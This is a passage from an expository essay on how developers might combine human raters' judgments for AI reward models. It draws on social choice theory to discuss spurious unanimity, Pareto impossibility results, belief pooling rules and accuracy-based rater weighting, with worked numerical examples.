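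They credit a similar example to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 considered a panel of experts asked how desirable and how likely the outcomes were. Raiffa noticed that every expert might prefer one option even though another had a higher expected value under the panel's average values and average probabilities, and he trusted the averages. Reward-model developers also consult raters on both questions, but they ask them together and get a single answer. Averaging raters 5 and 6 gives a 50% chance that the treatment lengthens life and a value of 0.5 for each of its possible results, so Raiffa would have chosen existing care.

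Philippe Mongin coined the term "spurious unanimity" for such agreement. His main example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing, westernized neighbor. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them consider their traditional way of life backward and expect the bridge to end it by bringing an influx of foreign goods and people. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact, adding only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

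He argues that society needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. People may prefer something out of mere taste, or without having thought about its effects. If society is also supposed to defer to individuals and not add reasons of its own, it can use only the reasons individuals have. In the bridge case these conflict, and the Pareto principle offers no way to decide between them. The observer therefore has no basis for endorsing or opposing the bridge.

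The claim that a preference is not itself a reason is the most disputable step. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate when they come from the people. A unanimous vote can make a choice legitimate even if some voters had tactical motives, and he doubts that spurious agreement seriously threatens democratic sovereignty. This matters for Coyne's distinction between labels that serve as evidence and labels that carry the public's authority. The agreement between raters 5 and 6 may count for something, whatever their reasons, if they are voting on behalf of the public. But if their labels are meant as evidence about which response would help the patient, the raters have given conflicting accounts of what the treatment does, and at least one is badly wrong.

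People can also agree spuriously on a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. If a developer asked raters to approve an aggregation rule, they could all say yes for the same reason.

### How much disagreement it takes

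Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, spurious unanimity arises whenever two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their beliefs differ even slightly. Suppose one person gives a drug a 52% chance of working and another gives it 51%, and both give an independent random draw a 97% chance of succeeding. The first person then gives "the drug works and the draw succeeds" a chance of 50.4%, and the second gives it 49.5%, so they disagree about whether this is more likely than not. Suppose an act leads to the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and to the second person's if it doesn't. Both prefer this act to the same act with the outcomes swapped, because each thinks it will probably lead to the outcome they prefer.

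There are infinitely many acts like this, but few resemble anything an AI system would write to a user. The result concerns all conceivable acts and does not estimate how often raters who approve a real response do so for incompatible reasons.

Spurious unanimity can also be harmless. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an act that gives person A a utility of 20 and person B a utility of −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Each assigns a 60% probability to the state that favors them, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and prefers the act to an alternative worth 0. If both thought the states equally likely, each would expect 5 and still prefer the act. Their disagreement raises the utility they expect from the act but doesn't change their choice. By contrast, no shared belief would make both duelists prefer fighting, or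 make both rater 5 and rater 6 prefer the treatment. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this difference to define a weaker version of the Pareto principle.

Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the opposite. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin again thinks society should not rely on their agreement.

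This extension is harder to accept. Two raters might both prefer a blunt, short response, one for its bluntness despite its length and the other for its length despite its bluntness. Each gets what they expected, and neither will have reason to change their mind later. If this kind of agreement didn't count, most agreement about anything with more than one feature wouldn't count either. The case against following raters 5 and 6 is stronger because one of them will be disappointed.

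### Why society would have to side with one person

One remedy is to require society to maximize expected utility with one belief and one value function, as each rater does. Society could then no longer prefer the treatment to existing care while preferring existing care to both of the treatment's possible results. But if society must also satisfy the full Pareto principle, it cannot compromise between the raters at all.

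To see this, imagine a second treatment that does the reverse of the first. It relieves pain in the state where the first lengthens life, and lengthens life in the state where the first relieves pain. Raters 5 and 6 each value it at 0.1, so both prefer the first treatment, and by the Pareto principle society does too. Let q be society's probability that the first treatment lengthens life, V(long) its value for a longer life in pain, and V(short) its value for a shorter life without pain. Society's preference for the first treatment means that

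q × V(long) + (1 − q) × V(short) > q × V(short) + (1 − q) × V(long)

which simplifies to

(2q − 1) × (V(long) − V(short)) > 0

The product is positive only if both factors have the same sign. If both are positive, society agrees with rater 5 that the treatment probably lengthens life and that a longer life in pain is better. If both are negative, society agrees with rater 6 on both points. Society cannot assign a probability of 50%, treat the two outcomes as equally good, or combine one rater's view of the facts with the other's values.

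Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended this result from a single comparison to all acts. He proved that when society and its members all satisfy Savage's axioms, only dictatorial rules satisfy weak forms of the Pareto principle. No rule satisfies a stronger form, which requires society to prefer an option whenever someone strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Even a dictatorship violates this requirement when the dictator is indifferent between the two options. The theorem depends on technical conditions, roughly that nobody's beliefs or values are a mixture of other people's. Without these conditions, some compromise rules may be possible.

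Mongin and Pivato explain why the conflict arises. The Pareto principle forces society's evaluation of an act to be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose raters 5 and 6 have equal weights. In the state where the treatment lengthens life, the sum multiplies rater 5's values by 0.9 and rater 6's by 0.1. In the other state, the multipliers are reversed. The sum therefore ranks a longer life first in one state and a painless one first in the other, but an expected-utility maximizer has the same value function in every state. The conflict disappears if the raters share their beliefs or their values. Otherwise, society has to give one of them zero weight.

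In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their collective beliefs only from members' beliefs and their collective values only from members' values. They assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member prefers another. They proved that such a group must always take its beliefs from a single member. A developer who pools raters' factual beliefs in one step and their values in another must therefore either let one rater decide the facts or sometimes overrule a unanimous label.

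These theorems give everyone an exact probability, but most people have only a rough idea of the odds. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, first circulated in 2025, shows that vaguer beliefs do not solve the problem. Nakamura lets individuals and society consider many probability distributions, each with a penalty that measures how implausible the person finds it and is zero for the most plausible ones. A person ranks act f at least as high as act g if, under every distribution, f's expected utility plus the penalty is at least g's expected utility. People may therefore leave some acts unranked.

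Suppose the Pareto principle holds and, for each person, there is some pair of outcomes that only that person cares about. Then society's values must again be a weighted sum of individual values, and any belief that society finds most plausible must also be among the most plausible beliefs of everyone with a positive weight. If two raters both take seriously any chance from 20% to 90% that a drug works, but one finds 60% most plausible and the other 61%, society must ignore one of them. In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues published a result for a simpler model, in which people either accept a belief or rule it out. In that model, society can give everyone a positive weight as long as their ranges overlap. Nakamura shows that overlap is not enough once people find some beliefs in their range more plausible than others.

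The relative fair rules avoid all these impossibilities because they give up more than expected utility. Mongin and Pivato report that dropping Savage's sure-thing principle does not by itself remove the conflict, which persists even if society satisfies only statewise dominance. This condition requires society to prefer one act to another whenever it prefers the first act's outcome in every state, and most decision theorists consider it a minimal condition of rational choice. A relative fair rule that recommends the treatment to satisfy raters 5 and 6 violates statewise dominance, since society prefers existing care in both states.

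### Probabilities as a measure of what matters

Kurata and Nakamura take their defense of the full Pareto principle from Sprumont (2018), *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*. Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities from their choices among acts, and Sprumont regards these probabilities as "just an abstract system of weights". The weights may reflect how likely the person thinks each state is, but also other things. Kurata and Nakamura suggest that someone might give more weight to rain in a drought-stricken region because rain there matters more to them, however likely they think it is.

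Sprumont also cites an example that Savage discussed with the economist Robert Aumann, about a man whose wife is gravely ill. Suppose the man thinks she has an 80% chance of dying, and money would be worth only a tenth as much to him without her. A ticket that pays a prize if she lives is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to him, and a ticket that pays the same prize if she dies is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so he chooses the first. An observer who assumed the prize was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he gave her a 71% chance of survival (0.2 out of 0.28), when he actually gives her 20%.

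If probabilities can express values in this way, two raters could agree and have the same numbers as raters 5 and 6 without either being mistaken. Suppose a town asks an AI system how to spend its reserve fund next year. One response recommends irrigation if the year is dry and flood defenses if it is wet. The other recommends splitting the money evenly between them in advance. A farmer and a riverside resident rate the responses, and both think a dry year has a 50% chance. The farmer always prefers irrigation but cares nine times as much about the money in a dry year. The resident always prefers flood defenses but cares nine times as much about the money in a wet year. The farmer would then choose like someone who thought a dry year had a 90% chance, and the resident like someone who thought it had a 10% chance. If each also valued the split at 0.6, their numbers would match those of raters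 5 and 6.

But neither person has the facts wrong, and both are right to prefer the conditional plan because it gives each of them what they want when it matters most to them. A rule that replaced their apparent beliefs of 90% and 10% with a shared 50% would recommend the split and leave both worse off by their own standards. Sprumont calls it dangerous to drop the Pareto principle in such contexts, which is correct in this example.

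One response is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "irrigation money in a dry year" and "irrigation money in a wet year" count as different outcomes with different values. That describes the farmer accurately, but Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorems need a wider range of acts than such descriptions allow. For example, no act can deliver "irrigation money in a dry year" during a wet year. They also warn that unless outcomes are assumed to have the same value in every state, a person's choices don't determine a unique probability, so there is no basis for calling the weights that person's beliefs.

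This warning is a particular problem for Kurata and Nakamura. Belief irrelevance is attractive because a forecast about a drug has no bearing on how bad a scar is. But if people's probabilities partly reflect what they find important, the axiom requires society to ignore some of those values when it ranks sure outcomes, and the reason for doing so is much less clear. The more the probabilities reflect a person's values, the stronger the case for the full Pareto principle over belief irrelevance.

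One can also argue for respecting beliefs that really are forecasts. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) compares the duel with a case in which a father can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for one of them. If he chooses the doctorate, the next school test decides which child gets it. Each child's welfare equals their years at university, and each thinks they have only a one-in-three chance of getting the better mark. Each therefore expects about 2.7 years from the test, and both prefer the three-year degrees. A society that adds up welfare would overrule them, because the doctorate provides eight years in total and the two degrees only six. Ceron and Vergopoulos find this as hard to accept as endorsing the duel. They consider it paternalistic to set aside people's beliefs whenever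 those beliefs differ, and they argue that valuing people as rational includes respecting their ability to weigh evidence and run their lives by it.

Taken together, the children's beliefs are too pessimistic. One of them must get the better mark, so their chances should add up to 100%, not 67%. If both accepted a chance of one half, the test would be worth four years to each, and both would prefer it to a three-year degree. The father's gamble is probably unappealing because one child ends up with nothing. A society that cared about how welfare is distributed could choose the two degrees for that reason, without relying on the children's pessimism.

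### A rater who has misread the evidence

Suppose a rater marks the drug as better than a week of rest because they misread a trial and think the drug has an 80% chance of working, when it worked for only 20% of patients. Sprumont's defense applies to this label only if the 80% reflects something the rater cares about, which is possible in principle but hard to believe here. The farmer cares more about irrigation in a dry year because dryness changes what irrigation is worth. Whether the drug works does not change what a cure, a week of illness or harm is worth to the patient. It only determines which of them follows if the patient takes the drug, and the value function already covers all three. The 80% is therefore almost certainly a forecast, which the rater would presumably lower after reading the trial correctly.

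Sprumont accepts that people differ in how likely they think events are, and that the Pareto principle is problematic when they do. He still objects that a good replacement for the principle would need to separate the part of a person's probability that is a forecast from the rest, and Savage's theory provides no way to do this. His objection is a reason for caution about overriding people's probabilities in general, but it does not support a particular probability that came from misreading a trial.

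The usual argument for deferring to people does not apply to such a number either. Gilboa and colleagues observe that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that someone has made a mistake. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar standard objection to the Pareto principle, which is that it extends people's authority from their values to the facts. A developer has no grounds to correct a rater who would rather be ill for a week than risk harm, but can use the trial to correct the 80%.

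Exempting spurious unanimity from the Pareto principle would not be enough either. Suppose raters 1 and 2 had both misread the trial and given the drug an 80% chance of working. They would agree about the facts as well as the values, so their unanimity would not be spurious. Society would still have to recommend the drug under the Pareto principle, although both raters would choose rest if they had read the trial correctly.

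## Combining values first and applying one shared belief

Ex post aggregation handles values and facts in separate steps. Society first combines people's value functions into one social value function, V. It then settles on one social belief, q, which gives each state a single probability. Finally, it scores each act by its expected value:

score of f = the sum, over all states s, of q(s) × V(f(s))

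V is usually a weighted sum of people's normalized value functions. The score is then the same weighted sum of their expected utilities, each computed with q instead of the person's own probabilities.

The choice of shared belief q doesn't affect the result for raters 5 and 6, who want the treatment for opposite reasons. With equal weights, response F (the treatment) scores 0.5 under any shared belief, and response Z (existing care) wins with 0.6.

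Raters 1 and 2 agree on the value of a cure, a week of illness and harm, but rater 1 gives the drug an 80% chance of working and rater 2 gives it a 30% chance. For this pair, the winning response therefore depends on q, the probability that society uses. If society uses their average belief, 55%, response A (the drug) scores 0.55 and beats rest. If society instead takes q from a trial in which the drug worked for 20% of patients, A scores 0.2 and rest wins.

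| | Each rater's own belief | The raters' average belief | A belief taken from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the drug | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B: rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F: the treatment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z: existing care | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging the beliefs reverses the verdict on the treatment but leaves the drug's score unchanged. With equal weights, the gap between the first two columns is a sum of covariances, one for each state. Each covariance measures whether the raters who think a state is more likely also put a higher value on the act's result in that state. Raters 5 and 6 each expect the result they want, so the covariance is 0.2 in both states, which adds up to the gap between 0.9 and 0.5. Raters 1 and 2 value the drug's possible results alike, so their covariances are zero. Averaging beliefs therefore removes the effect of people expecting what they want or what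 they fear, but it does not correct a simple mistake about whether a drug works.

### Unanimity about agreed probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues, who used the duel to argue against the full Pareto principle, also proposed a replacement. They call an act a lottery if everyone gives the same probabilities to its possible outcomes. Tossing a coin for a single dose of medicine is a lottery, but the treatment is not, because raters 5 and 6 disagree about the odds. Their restricted Pareto condition requires only that society be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is.

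If society and all its members maximize expected utility, the condition holds if and only if society's value function is a linear combination of its members' value functions and society's belief is a linear combination of its members' beliefs. The part about values is Harsanyi's theorem again, since Harsanyi studied gambles with agreed probabilities. The part about beliefs is more surprising, because a condition about acts on which people agree also limits what society may believe about everything else.

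The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of 50%. Society must give it 50% as well. If society gave it more, then for any outcome x that society prefers to an outcome y, it would prefer the act "x if the event happens, y if it doesn't" to the same act with x and y swapped. Every member would be indifferent between the two acts, so society's preference would violate the condition.

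Now suppose rater 1 gives each of two events an 80% chance and rater 2 gives each a 30% chance, but society gives the first 60% and the second 50%. The chances that the second event does not happen are then 20% for rater 1, 70% for rater 2 and 50% for society. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is a third event whose probability, for each rater and for society, is halfway between the chance that the first event happens and the chance that the second doesn't. Rater 1 gives this event (80 + 20) / 2 = 50%, rater 2 gives it (30 + 70) / 2 = 50%, and society gives it (60 + 50) / 2 = 55%. This contradicts the requirement that society give 50% to any event that all the raters give 50%. Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the raters' probabilities for that event, and a similar argument about mixtures shows that the dependence is linear.

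The theorem requires the coefficients on beliefs to add up to one, but any coefficient can be zero or negative, so one person could still supply all of society's beliefs and values. Gilboa and colleagues note that further conditions, adapted from Harsanyi and Mongin, make the coefficients positive. With positive coefficients, society's probability that the drug works must lie between 30% and 80%.

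### Brandl's equal weights

In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, the economist Florian Brandl fixes the coefficients. Leaving out anyone who is indifferent among all acts, society's belief is the plain average of people's beliefs, and its value function is the plain sum of their normalized value functions. Six axioms lead to this rule:

- Restricted monotonicity concerns a person who is indifferent among all acts and then acquires preferences. Suppose society was indifferent between f and g, and the person's new belief gives the outcomes of both acts the same probabilities as society's belief did. Society must then rank f and g as this person does.
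- Independence of redundant acts concerns a set of acts that contains, for every act outside it, one that each person finds equally good. Society's ranking within the set must not depend on people's preferences about the acts outside it.
- Faithfulness requires society to be indifferent among all acts if everyone else is.
- No belief imposition says that society's belief must differ from any one person's, unless the others would have produced the same belief without that person.
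- Continuity allows small changes in people's preferences to cause only small changes in society's.
- Anonymity says that names don't matter.

Restricted monotonicity and faithfulness together imply the restricted Pareto condition, which makes both combinations linear. Monotonicity also means that when one more person acquires preferences, society mixes that person's belief with the belief it already had. The newcomer therefore cannot change how much the others count relative to each other, so a person's weights can depend only on that person's own preferences. The weight on someone's belief also cannot switch from positive to negative. By continuity it would have to pass through zero, and in a group of two the other person would then impose their belief. Independence of redundant acts makes all the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal.

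If the restriction on monotonicity were dropped, the axiom and faithfulness would imply the full Pareto principle, and with it Mongin's impossibility result.

Brandl's theorem assumes at least three people and four outcomes. It also excludes groups whose members all have either the same value function or exactly opposite ones. Raters 1 and 2 are therefore excluded unless the operation is on the list, because they agree on the value of every other outcome. A rule could treat all acts as equally good for the excluded groups, follow Brandl's formula for all other groups, and still satisfy all six axioms. Brandl notes that this gap can be closed by letting the group's size vary and requiring that adding a person who is indifferent among all acts changes nothing.

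Anonymity is much easier to defend for values than for beliefs. A pharmacologist's opinion of a drug should probably count more than other people's, but their dislike of being ill should not. Without anonymity, Brandl's other axioms give each person two positive weights, which can differ, one for beliefs and one for values. A developer could then give extra weight to the pharmacologist's beliefs alone. The relative fair rules don't allow this, because they use a single weight for both.

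### Any shared belief satisfies belief irrelevance

Brandl's rule satisfies belief irrelevance, and the proof takes one line. A sure outcome x has the value V(x) in every state, and the probabilities in q add up to one, so

score of x = the sum, over all states s, of q(s) × V(x) = V(x)

The social belief has dropped out, so only a change in someone's values can alter the ranking of sure outcomes, as long as the weights in V do not depend on what people believe. With equal weights, for example, the operation scores 0.55 and a week of rest scores 0.5, whatever anyone believes about the drug.

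The proof does not depend on where q comes from, so belief irrelevance would hold whether a developer averaged the raters' beliefs, used the results of clinical trials or chose q arbitrarily. However, a rule would violate the axiom if its weights in V differed between two groups that differ only in their beliefs. The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues would allow such a difference because it applies to one group at a time.

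A developer therefore cannot use belief irrelevance to decide whether raters' factual beliefs should count, because the relative fair rules use those beliefs, an evidence-based rule discards them, and both satisfy the axiom. The rules differ in which unanimous preferences they respect. The full Pareto principle requires each rater's own belief to count. Under the restricted condition with positive coefficients, society's belief must be a weighted average of the raters' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues' 2013 no-betting condition is intermediate, since it respects a unanimous preference only if everyone would also have that preference under some shared belief.

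A developer who relies on evidence alone has to give up even the restricted condition. Suppose raters 1 and 2 both gave the drug a 50% chance of working, which would make both indifferent between the drug and rest. Since they agree about the probabilities, the condition would require society to be indifferent too, even if a trial had found a success rate of 20%.

Mongin and Pivato (2019) offer a replacement in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty, which can be thought of as coin tosses and disputed facts. Society must respect unanimous preferences between gambles on the coin, with the disputed facts held fixed, but need not respect other unanimous preferences about uncertain acts. Under their other assumptions, which include expected utility for society, the social value function is still a weighted sum of individual ones, but society's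 belief about the disputed facts no longer has to be connected to its members' beliefs.

The difference from the restricted condition is what counts as agreement. In the proof of the theorem on linear combinations, raters 1 and 2 both gave 50% to an event assembled from disputed facts, but only because 80 and 20 have the same average as 30 and 70. Gilboa and colleagues treat such a coincidence like agreement about a coin toss, whereas Mongin and Pivato do not.

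Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue for separating the question of what society should believe, which is about knowledge, from the question of how to weigh people's interests, which is about ethics. They see no reason for one theorem to answer both. Their theorem relies on events such as a late decimal digit of an unknown number between 0 and 1 being a 7. People may disagree completely about the number, but if their probabilities are spread smoothly, they will all give a digit far enough along about a 10% chance of being a 7. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about acts that depend on later and later digits. This is enough to make society's value function a weighted sum, and it leaves society's beliefs open.

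These results support taking values from the raters and the drug's success rate from trials. But they do not establish which evidence to trust, and when there is no trial, the raters' opinions may be the best evidence available.

### Averages that lose information

Averaging beliefs can go wrong even when everyone has reasoned perfectly. In Mongin and Pivato's example, someone draws a card from a pack that is 49% red cards, 49% black cards and 2% joker. Alice and Bob can jointly bet on a red or black card, or on the joker. Alice then learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob learns privately that it is not red.

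| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob's belief | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Average belief | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| What follows from both facts | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Alice and Bob each give the joker a 4% chance, so both prefer to bet against it. They also agree on the probabilities of winning each bet, so the restricted Pareto condition applies and society must bet against the joker too. But their combined information rules out both black and red, so the card must be the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance, because Alice and Bob agree only because each lacks the other's information. Weighting their beliefs unequally does not help, since any weighted average of 4% and 4% is 4%.

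Raters could easily be in this position. Suppose an illness has three possible causes, and a drug works against the first and the third. One rater has seen a test that rules out the first cause, and another has seen a test that rules out the third. Both might confidently recommend the drug, although the two tests together show that it will fail.

Society could instead average what Alice and Bob believed at the start and then update on what each has learned. This gives the right answer, but Mongin and Pivato observe that the averaging adds nothing, because Alice's and Bob's current beliefs already reveal that the card is the joker. They also reject the view that averaging is meant only for beliefs formed before any information arrives, since almost any real opinion already reflects some information. Brandl answers that the problem disappears if people are able and willing to share what they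 know, but raters who label responses separately have no opportunity to do so.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, offers a different way to pool beliefs. Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them:

q(s) is proportional to p_1(s)^w_1 × p_2(s)^w_2 × … × p_n(s)^w_n

The weights add up to one, and society rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to one. With equal weights, Alice's zero eliminates black and Bob's zero eliminates red, so the joker gets 100%. For raters 1 and 2, the square root of 0.8 × 0.3 is about 0.49 and the square root of 0.2 × 0.7 is about 0.37. Rescaling gives the drug a 57% chance, and the drug still beats rest.

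Dietrich's main argument is that if everyone receives the same news, society should reach the same result whether it pools beliefs before or after the news arrives. Linear averaging fails this test. In a variation on the duel, Dietrich considers three states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The two men's probabilities for these states average 50%, 10% and 40%. Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. Updating the average gives the first man an 83% chance of being stronger, but averaging the two men's updated beliefs (94% and 50%) gives 72%. With the values in the example, the duel is worth about 0.08 to society at 83% and −0.19 at 72%, compared with 0 for no duel, so society favors the duel only if it pools before updating. Geometric pooling gives 80% in either order.

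Dietrich proves that when people's values are fixed, a rule passes this test, is continuous and satisfies a minimal Pareto condition if and only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. The Pareto condition applies only when people agree on every probability, because agreement about one event can rest on opposed beliefs. In Dietrich's example, two groups think Brexit will harm the economy, but one believes that government advisers said so and can be trusted, while the other believes that the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. The theorem does not hold when there are only two states, as in the simplified drug example, where the axioms also allow linear averages of beliefs.

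Geometric pooling has a weakness too, because its result depends on how finely one describes the states. Suppose rater 1 divides the 20% chance that the drug fails into 19% for too low a dose and 1% for the wrong diagnosis, while rater 2 divides their 70% into 1% and 69%. Neither has changed their mind about whether the drug works, but the geometric pool rises from 57% to 79%, while the linear average stays at 55%. Dietrich accepts that this is the main argument for linear pooling, but replies that people also revise their opinions when given a more detailed list of possibilities, so neither method is stable in practice.

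Geometric pooling solves the card problem because anyone with a positive weight can eliminate a state by giving it a probability of zero, but this also makes it risky. The result is correct for Alice and Bob, who have good reasons for their zeros. But if rater 1 had misread a trial and become certain that the drug works, the pooled probability that it works would also be 1, as long as rater 2 thought it possible. Dietrich assumes that at least one state remains possible for everyone, since nobody can have conclusive evidence against the truth. People can be certain without conclusive evidence, though, and we cannot tell from a rater's zero whether it came from a laboratory report or a misunderstanding.

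### Keeping more than one belief

Society could also use a set of beliefs instead of a single one. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), by Alon and Gayer, gives society one value function, which is a weighted average of the individual ones, and a set of beliefs, each of which is a weighted average of individual beliefs. Society scores an act by its lowest expected value over the set. If society keeps every weighted average of the beliefs of raters 1 and 2, its probabilities for the drug run from 30% to 80%. The drug then scores 0.3, so society prefers rest.

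Relative maximin also gives the drug 0.3, but it takes the minimum over people, whereas Alon and Gayer's rule takes it over beliefs. The two rules differ on the operation, which is certain to end the illness but leaves a scar. Raters 1 and 2 agree on the value of the other outcomes but not of the scar, so the operation is worth 0.8 to rater 1 and 0.3 to rater 2. Relative maximin scores it at 0.3 and rejects it, as it does the drug. With equal weights on values, Alon and Gayer's rule scores it at 0.55 and accepts it, because no fact about the operation is in dispute. Their rule therefore allows caution about a drug without settling how to treat people fairly. It also satisfies belief irrelevance, since a sure outcome has the same expected value under every belief in the set.

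One condition behind the rule, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, requires a more demanding kind of consensus, in which each person thinks, using their own belief, that one act is better than another for everybody. Rater 5 thinks the treatment would be worth 0.9 to rater 5 but only 0.1 to rater 6, who would get 0.6 from existing care. Raters 5 and 6 therefore have no consensus that society must respect. But complementary ignorance is still a problem, because every belief in the set gives Alice and Bob's joker a 4% chance.

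Individuals may also have several beliefs. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider people who rank an act f at least as high as an act g only if f does at least as well under every probability they find plausible. If neither act passes this test against the other, they reserve judgment. The usual Pareto principle ignores reserved judgments, so Kurata and Nakamura examine a counterpart under which society must not rank f at least as high as g if nobody does.

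This requirement leads to another impossibility, though it sounds harmless. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both find any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each state. At 80% for the state that favors her, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she does not rank the status quo at least as high. Neither does Bob, because he expects 10 at 80% for the other state. Society must therefore not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But the reform's average value to the two of them is −20 in each state, so a society that weighs them equally has to prefer the status quo whatever it believes. Ann and Bob's unanimity is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs.

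Kurata and Nakamura prove that if each person cares about some pair of outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent, this principle requires society either to adopt one person's values or to count only the values of people who all hold the same single, exact belief. They then limit the principle to acts whose outcomes involve no conflict between people's values. Under this version, whichever plausible belief is picked from each person, society must keep at least one belief that is a weighted average of those picked.

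Suppose Ann and Bob both value the reform at 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann gives the first state a chance of 60% to 80%, and Bob gives it 20% to 30%. Neither ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo, since Ann expects −10 from it at 60% and Bob expects −40 at best. A society that kept only the belief of 80% would expect 10 and adopt the reform. The limited principle rules this out, because if we pick 60% from Ann and 30% from Bob, society must keep some belief between those two figures. Kurata and Nakamura's rule therefore prevents society from discarding doubts that people share. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) obtains a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values.

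The rule also prevents society from replacing mistaken beliefs. Raters 1 and 2 assign exact probabilities of 80% and 30%, so society would have to keep at least one probability between 30% and 80%, even after a trial had found 20%. A rater who has to mark one response as better cannot reserve judgment.

### Experts on different questions

Linear and geometric pooling give each person the same weight on every subject. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, illustrates this limitation with Laura and Ray, who sit on a central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. Laura is an expert on the labor market and Ray on real estate. The committee wants to know how likely the rise is to do only limited damage to both markets.

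| | Labor market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Any linear average gives a 9% chance of limited damage to both markets. But if the committee trusted each expert on their own subject, it would give limited damage a 90% chance in each market, and therefore at least an 80% chance in both. No linear average can produce this result, because giving more weight to Laura's opinion of the labor market also gives more weight to her opinion of real estate. The agreement on 9% is also spurious, because Laura is worried about real estate and Ray about jobs.

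Hill's solution is to pool confidence along with probabilities. Laura might hold with little confidence that the chance of limited damage to the labor market is exactly 90%, but with much more confidence that it is above 70%. Hill represents this with a series of nested sets of probabilities, which become wider as the required confidence rises. To reach a consensus, each person sets aside their least confident beliefs until what remains is compatible with what the others have kept. In the version that averages confidence levels, the group's best guess is the set of probabilities p that minimizes

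the sum, over all people i and issues j, of w_ij × (distance between p and person i's belief about issue j)

If each person has a single weight and the distance covers all states at once, this procedure reproduces the older methods. Squared distance gives linear pooling, and relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives geometric pooling. In Hill's view, both methods assume that each person is equally well informed about everything.

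Separate weights for each issue remove that assumption. Suppose each expert gets a weight of 0.75 on their own subject and 0.25 on the other's, and their opinions about the joint event get very little weight. The group then gives limited damage a probability of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% in each market. If two events each have a 70% chance, both must happen at least 40% of the time, so the group's probability for both is 40% instead of 9%. A pharmacologist and a surgeon could differ in the same way about a plan that works only if both a drug and an operation succeed, and a developer who averaged their forecasts would be far too pessimistic.

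Hill allows the weights to reflect either people's confidence in their own opinions or someone else's assessment of their expertise. Self-reported confidence would be a poor basis for weighting raters, because a person who has misread a trial can be just as confident as one who has read it correctly. A developer would need some independent measure of how much each rater knows about each subject.

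## Giving more weight to raters who predict better

If some raters know more than others, a developer could ask raters factual questions with known answers and give those who do well more weight in the pool. Belief irrelevance allows this only if the extra weight applies to what a rater predicts and not to what the rater wants.

Suppose a drug works for 20% of patients. Rater 7 knows this, while nine other raters think it works for 80%. All ten value a cure at 1, a week of illness at 0.5 and harm at 0. With equal weights, the drug scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 and beats rest, which scores 0.5. If the developer gives rater 7 a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others, the drug's score falls to 0.26 and rest correctly ranks higher.

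In the next prompt, a user asks for a thank-you note for a relative. No disputed fact is involved, so each possible note is in practice a sure outcome. Rater 7 slightly prefers terse answers and values a two-line note at 0.6 and a long, warm one at 0.5. The other nine raters each value the terse note at 0.1 and the warm one at 0.9. With equal weights, the warm note wins easily. But if rater 7 has a weight of 0.9 for having been right about a drug, the terse note wins by 0.55 to 0.54, even though the other nine strongly prefer the warm one.

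This violates belief irrelevance. If rater 7 had shared the others' mistake about the drug, all ten would have had equal weights and the warm note would have won. The two cases differ only in what rater 7 believes, yet society's ranking of two sure outcomes changes.

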